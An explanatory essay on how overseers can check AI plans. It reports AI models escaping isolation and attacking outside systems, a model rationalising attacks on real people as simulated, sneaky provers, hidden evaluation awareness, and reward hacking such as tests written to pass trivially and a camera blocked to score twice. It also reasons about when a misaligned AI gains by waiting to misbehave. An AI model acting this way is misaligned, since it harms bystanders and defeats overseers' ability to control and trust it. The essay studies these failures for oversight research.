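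Whether an AI gains by waiting to misbehave depends on how much more it could do later. If misbehaving during the pilot would get it 10 units of what it wants, and misbehaving after the last checkpoint would get it 1,000, waiting is better for it if its chance of lasting that long is above 1%. If misbehaving later would get it only 20, that chance must be above 50%. An overseer should therefore avoid a final approval that suddenly gives an AI much more power than it had during the tests.

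It is better still to have no last checkpoint, so that the board keeps the right to take the AI off the plan at any time, even after the closures are permanent. That wouldn't worry the nurses, because they need to know that the four departments will stay open but don't need the same AI to keep running them.

### How OpenAI stages its own models

OpenAI approves AI models in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The details below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. A model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

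| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers use it for | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and later investigation |

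Staff use is a useful intermediate stage because it gives the model real access before the model is released to the public. If a model behaves well only in obvious tests, staff use may expose that. But OpenAI calls the start of staff use a large change in risk, since the model can then directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its AI. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests the model partly by replaying records of real programming work.

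The first stage has already done harm outside OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, an agent in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

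OpenAI can now stop its models much faster. Its monitors automatically halt the work if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Limiting losses depends on this kind of speed, because an AI can do a great deal in two and a half hours.

OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass, and it earns money when they do. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Much like Staw's students, these leaders are judging a project they chose. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside research groups would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring.

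OpenAI also wants something close to approval that expires. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a full argument from evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI considers that a distant goal because each increase in capability brings new and complicated behaviour. A model can therefore pass one review and then change so much in further training that the result no longer applies.

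## Asking the AI for reasons people can check

Checkpoints and stages give an overseer evidence only after a plan has begun, which is too late if the first step can kill someone. To judge a plan beforehand, the overseer can ask the AI why the plan should work and check the answer. Doctors already face a similar problem with AIs that recommend treatment for *sepsis*, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages the organs.

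### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, blood pressure stays dangerously low, and more than 40% of hospital patients who have it die. Doctors can raise the pressure with fluids through a drip or with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Traditionally, they give fluids until more fluid stops helping, then start vasopressors, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still disputed.

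Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to learn better doses from old hospital records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they divided the stays of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 states according to the patient's condition. For each state, the system recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if not.

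The system can't experiment on patients, so it has to work out from the records what each dose tends to lead to. Leaving out some detail, it gives every dose $a$ in every state $s$ a value

$$Q(s,a) = \text{average of } \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state the patient is in four hours later and $a'$ is any dose the system could recommend then. Suppose that patients who get a lot of fluid usually move to a state from which 70% can survive with the best later doses, while those who get vasopressors early move to one from which 80% can. The system will recommend vasopressors, even if few doctors gave them and the patient's readings look worse for the next four hours. It can also join one doctor's best early decision to another doctor's best later one, and so recommend a course of treatment that nobody in the records received.

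It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given patients, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, which summarises the original 2018 study. Doctors rarely use vasopressors. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* describes a similar system, and in the records behind it, doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. A doctor at the bedside can't easily tell whether such advice is an improvement or a fault.

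### What old records can show about new advice

The researchers developed the system on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that death rates were significantly lower among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI would have recommended. Patients did worse the further their actual dose was from the recommended one.

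Studies of IMF loans had the same selection problem. Doctors give unusual doses to unusual patients, and a patient who is collapsing may get an extreme dose and die regardless of treatment. Doctors also respond to things that aren't in the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that can't be logged electronically. Without this data, the AI could recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much.

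There is also a shortage of relevant patients. To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers can reweight old records so that patients treated as the AI would have treated them count for more. In the simplest version, a patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the product runs over all the patient's four-hour blocks. If the AI always recommends a single dose, one block in which the doctor gave something else makes the weight zero. Suppose that a doctor and the AI agree in 70% of blocks and a patient's record covers three days, or 18 blocks. Only 0.7¹⁸ of the records, about 0.16%, would match all the way through, which is 28 patients out of 17,083. Researchers can soften the calculation by supposing that the AI sometimes picks other doses, but the estimate still rests heavily on a small number of people. The more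 unusual the AI's advice is, the fewer past patients can tell us anything about it.

### Four doses that are almost always wrong

A more modest check is whether the AI avoids doses that are clearly dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four such hazards for sepsis, then used a large set of hospital records to count how often doctors had chosen them.

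| Hazard | How often doctors did this when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, for a patient with very low blood pressure | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| The maximum dose of vasopressor, for a patient with high blood pressure | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 54% of 661 |
| The maximum dose of fluid, for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37% of 9,409 |

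The AI Clinician chose three of the four hazardous doses less often than the doctors did, and the other (no fluid for a patient who seems to lack it) showed no clear difference. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous dose. Over the whole dataset, the doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929. The retrained AI still recommended hazardous doses because a penalty discourages them but doesn't forbid them.

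Blocking them outright might not be wise either. Doctors left more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure almost untreated. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be otherwise relatively well, so the doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. If so, the definition of the hazard leaves out something the doctors could see.

The study's results also give a reason to distrust the estimates of how much good the AI would do. The study used the old records to estimate the value of the original AI's policy at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. The 2018 system gave 100 points for survival and took away 100 for death. If this study used the same scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that 99.75% of sepsis patients survive, and it is very hard to believe that any way of adjusting two drugs could achieve that.

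An overseer can use a list of hazards without understanding the AI's reasoning. The hospital board could refuse any plan that leaves someone more than 40 minutes from an emergency department, however good the AI's argument for it. But a list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Advice to give a patient somewhat less fluid and more vasopressor than usual breaks none of the four rules, so the doctor still has to decide whether to trust it.

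### Doctors on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors make that decision. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin patient, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors prescribed doses, read an AI's recommendation and could then change the prescription. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically. The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved an extreme overdose or underdose.

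Doctors stopped the AI in 83% of the unsafe cases, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior doctor's opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. They also stopped it in 29% of the safe cases. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe advice.

These are good results for human oversight, but the 29% would matter more if unsafe advice were rarer than in the experiment, where it made up a third of the recommendations. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice 10% of the time and doctors rejected advice at the same rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 261 of the 900 safe ones, so about three quarters of the advice they rejected would be safe.

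The AI's screen also gave four kinds of explanation: the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, the past cases that had most influenced it, the predicted effect on the risk of death, and how much better the AI rated this dose than the alternatives. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where the doctors looked. The glasses worked for 19 doctors, apparently from the same group of 38.

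The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation got about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference could be due to chance, though Nagendran and colleagues say the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. An overseer may therefore say that an AI's reasons were helpful after hardly reading them.

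The doctors didn't need the explanations, because most specialists would reject the unsafe doses on sight. The researchers had chosen the doses for that reason and had other specialists confirm it. A doctor could therefore do very well by rejecting any dose that was far from their own. Following that rule would also mean rejecting every recommendation that was unusual but correct, and neither experiment included any of those. Festor and colleagues recognise this gap and call it the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't have chosen, and doctors will have to tell its discoveries from its errors.

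Doctors also do worse when the error is less obvious. The OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), a brief AI-written summary, reports that more than 200 physicians in Spain often trusted wrong treatment advice from an AI even when data on patients' recovery contradicted it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment on monitoring patients remotely in which accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50–60%. When the predictions were badly wrong, performance collapsed, even though the screen also showed explanatory data that didn't support them.

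### Is a plan easier to check than to make?

People have also argued at length about the general problem of checking an AI's plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, considers plans powerful enough to stop anybody from later building an AI that kills everyone. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not safely check such a plan if it came from an AI far more capable than they are. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

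Arithmetic shows what Christiano has in mind. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. Other claims are much harder to check. To check that a chess move guarantees a win, you have to consider every reply the opponent could make, which is about as hard as finding the move. The claim "This plan will shorten waits without doing serious harm" is more like the chess claim, because it has to hold however patients and nurses behave and however bad the flu season is.

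Yudkowsky argues that if people already knew how to achieve such a result, they could do it themselves, so the AI's plan must depend on knowledge they lack. That may be true of the plans he is thinking of, but many useful plans need only more work than anyone has had time for. The hospital network's own planners could have found that ambulances bunch together at shift changes if somebody had spent a year comparing records.

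He then infers that people couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. But they may still be able to confirm something they didn't know once somebody points it out. A planner can check the claim about shift changes against a month of ambulance logs in an afternoon, and some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned to use them. It is much harder to notice what the AI has left out. The planner could confirm from the logs that ambulances bunch and still not discover that the AI has counted 80 beds where there are 40.

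Finally, Yudkowsky concludes that a plan isn't safe to approve if people can't fully work out its effects. That standard seems right for a single irreversible act that affects everyone on Earth, where 90% certainty is nowhere near enough. The hospital board doesn't need that much certainty and can go ahead at 90% if it is able to stop later.

He also argues that you couldn't be sure of catching every trick of a hostile person, even one only as clever as you. I think Christiano's experience of research is a weaker reply to this argument.

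 Suppose that reviewers catch 99% of ordinary faulty plans. If an honest AI proposes 300 faulty plans among 1,000, three get through. Now suppose that an AI with a wrong goal drafts 300 faulty plans, can predict which ones the reviewers would miss, and submits only one of those. The chance that it has at least one to submit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The reviewers' excellent record would tell them almost nothing about the plan in front of them. (Developers who train an AI on people's approval of its plans, as in the next section, have to worry about this too.)

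Engineers and scientists seldom face an opponent like that. Most of their colleagues want the work to succeed, and they soon discover a bad engine design because the engine doesn't run. But Christiano is defending a smaller claim than the one Yudkowsky attacks. His example is an AI's contributions to AI safety research, which people can examine one at a time and test before relying on them. The hospital closures are closer to Christiano's case than to Yudkowsky's, so the board should be able to learn a good deal by checking the AI's reasons, provided the AI isn't choosing them just to win the board's approval.

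### Training an AI to convince a weaker checker

Developers can try to train AIs to give reasons that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model, the prover, write out solutions to school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier rated highly, provided they were correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

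The researchers used the game because training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as it would have with ordinary training.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training that makes an honest AI easier to follow can make a dishonest one harder to catch. An overseer therefore has to know which kind of AI they are dealing with. The verifier also learned from problems with known answers, which nobody has for hospital closures.

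### Setting two AIs against each other

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Their reasoning resembles the chess example. If each player has 30 possible moves at each turn, a claim about the next six moves covers 30⁶ lines of play, or 729 million. If one AI defends the claim and the other attacks it, they take turns picking their best moves, and the judge only has to check one line of six moves. If the attacker can't find a line that refutes the claim, that is good evidence that none exists.

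Researchers have tested debate mostly with questions about long stories that the debaters can read but the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate, and compared judges who saw the debates with judges who had no help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters, and compared debate with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

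| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |

The judges' one reliable tool was software that checked whether a debater's quotation came from the story. A hospital board would need something similar, such as direct access to the ambulance logs and bed counts. Otherwise, each AI could invent figures.

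Debate helps less when the judge already has all the facts but can't reason as well as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) that debate still beat a single adviser in such cases, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. The board hasn't seen all the data, and it might not follow the argument even if it had.

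Experiments from 2025 tested questions closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and found that their judgments were 10% more accurate with two opposing AIs than with one AI adviser. People who began with mistaken views improved less than the others.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimated how often a weaker overseer succeeds as the stronger AI's lead in ability grows. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91%. Against an AI with that lead, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, 10% when it had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code, and 9% in a war game. The low figures are for games in which the stronger AI is trying to beat its overseer, so they apply more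 to the AI with a wrong goal than to the honest one.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a very long argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, but an opponent who challenges any particular step will probably look foolish. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in 2020, after human debaters had used such arguments successfully. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those probabilities don't greatly change the final answer, but they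 might for a plan that fails if one number is wrong.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a plan

In mathematics, people can now rely on results that they couldn't have found and may not yet understand. AI systems proved a number of long-standing conjectures in 2026, and many of the proofs came in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, no matter how clever or deceptive the AI is or how strange the proof looks.

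People still have to read the statement that the AI has proved, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a mathematician can check a page of definitions and leave thousands of lines of proof to the program.

Parts of the hospital plan would allow this kind of check. Software could confirm that a staff rota never leaves a department without a senior doctor, or that the ambulance routes on a map are as short as the AI claims. Software can't check the plan as a whole, because its success depends on premises about the world. A program can verify that four departments have enough beds if 30% of minor cases go to family doctors, but not that 30% will go. After the closure in Finland, for example, visits to ordinary daytime clinics didn't rise.

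The board can at least ask the AI to list its premises separately from its reasoning. If a program confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, the members can spend all their time checking the premises. They still won't know whether the list leaves out something important, such as how many nurses would quit.

### Stated reasons that don't match conduct

All these methods rely on what an AI says, which may not be what guides its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The worst was an attempted cyberattack on people who had nothing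 to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

The model had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether that belief explained the attack. The researchers replayed the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could affect anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they stopped it and asked it about the target.

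With about four additions, most of the model's answers said that an attack would be outside its task and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models tested this way showed the same kind of gap between answers and conduct, though mostly a smaller one.

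The model gave poor reasons for concluding that the target was simulated. For example, it noticed that the target's files included instructions for AI assistants and concluded that the target must be an AI. A person who uses AI assistants would have the same instructions, so the observation fits both explanations equally well. Järviniemi and colleagues found many such mistakes, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", which probably served the model's drive to finish its task. Their explanation is tentative because they had no access to how Anthropic trained the model.

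Invalid reasons that look convincing are worse for an overseer than no reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident inside Anthropic, one of its monitoring systems would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A hospital AI could similarly explain away each bad result at month three and leave notes that read like careful analysis.

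The model did answer the direct questions correctly once it had enough evidence. A board could therefore give a fresh copy of the AI the record of the work, ask whether the next step would harm anyone, and stop the plan if it answered yes. Nobody tested this as a safeguard here, and it would have failed on the original evidence, when the model still tended to answer that its target was simulated.

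Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is unclear. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which may explain their lower rates.

### Reading what the AI doesn't say

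If an AI's words are unreliable, an overseer might look at the calculations that produce them. A language model represents whatever it is working on as long lists of numbers, its *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool at Anthropic that translates these numbers into ordinary text. One model, $V$, turns a list of activations $z$ into a description, and a second, $R$, tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training makes the error

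$$\lVert z - R(V(z)) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers hard to rebuild, so the descriptions should become more informative, and in tests they did.

Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to examine it and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Reading its written reasoning would not have revealed this. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code or invent plausible details. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

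Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may be revealing less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team he leads at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, and has shifted from trying to explain them completely to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that read activations, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

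A reliable version would help the hospital board most if the AI had the wrong goal. If the AI's activations often represented recorded waits but rarely patients, or often represented how the board would react to a figure, the members would have a reason for suspicion that the AI's explanations would not have given them. It would help much less if the AI had made an honest mistake. If the AI wrongly believed the network had 80 beds, its activations and its report would both reflect that belief, and the board could correct it only by having someone count the beds.

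## Training AI only on plans an overseer can foresee

Checking an AI's reasons is hardest when it proposes a plan that none of its overseers would have thought of. Developers could avoid this by not training the AI to make such plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed at Google DeepMind and called "myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval". Developers reward each step for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be, but not for what actually happens later. The AI then has little reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. It misses some excellent plans as well as some disastrous ones, but overseers don't have to tell them apart.

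### Rewarding a step before its results are in

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward a step for everything that follows from it. At step $t$, training pushes the AI towards the action $a_t$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation the AI is in, $r$ is the reward for taking an action in that situation, and $T$ is the last step. The sum adds up all the later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the ways events might go. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Under MONA, training pushes the AI towards the action with the highest value of

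$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an advance estimate of how much the step will help later.

Suppose the hospital AI can keep all six emergency departments open or choose one of three closure plans. The numbers are invented. Every closure plan starts with a loss of 20 because waits get longer.

| Plan | Early result | Later measured gain | Board's estimate of later gain | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
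|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closures with a benefit the board can see | −20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Better closures with a benefit the board can't see | −20 | 90 | 5 | 70 | −15 |
| Closures that shorten recorded waits because patients give up | −20 | 95 | 5 | 75 | −15 |

Ordinary training favours the last plan, which leaves patients without care, while MONA favours the plan the board understands. If the last plan weren't an option, ordinary training would choose the best plan, but MONA still wouldn't.

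An AI trained with MONA is less likely to learn plans that do early harm than plans that help from the start, because the board's estimate of the later gain has to exceed the harm. If the board understood the plan but estimated its later gain at 15 instead of 50, the AI would learn to keep all six departments open, and the network would lose a real gain of 40. This wrong stop would happen during training, before anyone had seen the plan.

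The overseer can put a lot of work into the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning a research project or opening a prediction market. The AI could also explain its step first, although this gives it more opportunity to talk the overseer into approving. The overseer should exclude only what actually happened after the AI took the step.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns high reward through an undesirable series of steps, at least two of which pay off only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the AI gains nothing by setting up rewards for later steps. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, because the AI can still gain by making the current step look better than it is.

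What counts as a step therefore matters a great deal. If the hospital AI submits a complete two-year plan, the whole plan is one step, and training rewards the AI for whichever plan most impresses the board. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### An AI that writes its own tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, then wrote a program to pass them. This setup imitates an overseer who relies on an AI to help set the standard for its own work.

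A second language model marked the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these was true. It had no instructions to consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The average mark counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program, which was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. (There were also small penalties for mistakes such as writing the wrong number of tests.)

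MONA and ordinary training both used these rewards, except that in ordinary training the reward for the program also counted towards the step of writing the tests. An AI trained the ordinary way could therefore earn more in that step by writing tests that made the program easy to write.

Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it something to learn. They suspect this affected its learning in subtle ways.

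After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both versions were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For one problem, the program had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary version tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tried whole sentences.

By about 500 rounds, the ordinary version was clearly cheating. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program then returned whatever list it received. The MONA version's program sorted the list, which took only eight more characters and lowered its score by 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary version settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer.

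Farquhar and colleagues trained each version ten times. The ordinary version earned more of the reward the researchers measured, but the MONA version did better on high-quality tests they had kept back. An overseer who could see only the measured reward would have wrongly chosen the ordinary version.

It isn't obvious why the MONA version wrote good tests, since easy tests can also be correct and should have earned as much as thorough ones in the first step. David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed this with Filan (2025) in *43*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He thought the model marking the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, despite its instructions. The researchers never tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the reason to write easy tests, but the AI probably wrote good ones because of how they were marked. If an overseer doesn't favour thorough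 work, the result may depend on what the AI did before training.

The MONA version also sometimes cheated within a single step by writing a program that listed the right answer to each test. The penalty for long programs discouraged this. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to find and fix because an AI has fewer ways to fool its overseer in one step than in ten.

In an experiment on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, but training with MONA did not.

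### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a simulated agent that pushes two boxes around a 4-by-4 grid with a hole in one corner. The designers wanted exactly one box in the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and a run could last at most 50 moves. If the agent first blocked the camera's view with one box, the run continued after the other went in, so the agent could put both in the hole.

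Suppose the intended route takes 10 moves and blocking the camera takes 20. The agent earns 0.90 for the intended route and 1.80 for blocking the camera. The researchers also kept an ideal score that the agent never saw, which subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one. By that score, blocking the camera earns −0.20.

The researchers based the approval on how well an agent that always behaved as intended would do from each position. Moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward and doesn't help such an agent finish sooner, so the MONA agent had no incentive to do it. It learned to put one box in the hole, while the agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera.

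The researchers also used MONA to retrain an agent that already used the trick of blocking the camera every time, and it learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new agent had. This is good evidence that the rewards made the difference, because this agent couldn't have avoided the trick just by failing to discover it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from DeepMind's released results, then tried a less perfect overseer. DeepMind had calculated its approval from the right behaviour, which a real overseer wouldn't know in advance. Heath instead trained two simple models on examples, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to the trick. The approval was the difference between their predictions.

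| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval usually failed the task completely. The last row gives the best of several short runs, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the 0% in that row is not very reassuring. With more training, the agent might become competent or might discover the trick.

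### Planning further ahead with an unreliable overseer

Developers can also train an AI in a way that falls between MONA and ordinary training, by counting the actual rewards for the next few steps and using the overseer's approval for whatever comes after. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the camera task. As they increased the number of steps, which they call the horizon, the agent generally did the task better but also blocked the camera more often.

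They then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor judgement, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons. When the researchers removed approval completely, the agent cheated less than it did with very unreliable approval, so a sufficiently bad overseer may be worse than none. However, without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all.

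How far an agent can safely plan depends on how long it takes to cheat. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without cheating. An overseer who doesn't know what tricks are possible has to guess at a safe limit.

A longer training horizon is a risky way to let an AI learn farsighted plans. The hospital closures take more than six months to show a benefit. An AI trained on a full year of waiting times could learn which closures help, even if the board couldn't foresee it. But a year is also long enough for the AI to learn that recorded waits fall when patients give up.

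### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might try to improve its estimates by running the rest of the plan and checking the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a separate, fixed model complete the task and basing approval on its result. The AI in training soon learned to word its summaries so that the other model used information the summaries were supposed to leave out. The AI no longer had any reason to cooperate with its own later steps, but it could get the same benefit by influencing the other model.

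The table lists six ways of deciding on approval, roughly from safest to least safe according to Farquhar and colleagues.

| What the overseer bases approval on | Cheating that training could still reward |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help if the overseer finished the plan | Making a single step look more helpful than it is |
| How useful the step looks if the AI carries on | The same, with more freedom for the AI's own plans |
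| The forecast of a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Tricks the predictor foresees but doesn't report as tricks |
| The result when the overseer finishes the plan, in a simulation or in reality | Tricks the overseer might complete without noticing |
| The result when the AI finishes the plan in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation |
| The real result of the AI's plan | Everything that ordinary training would reward |

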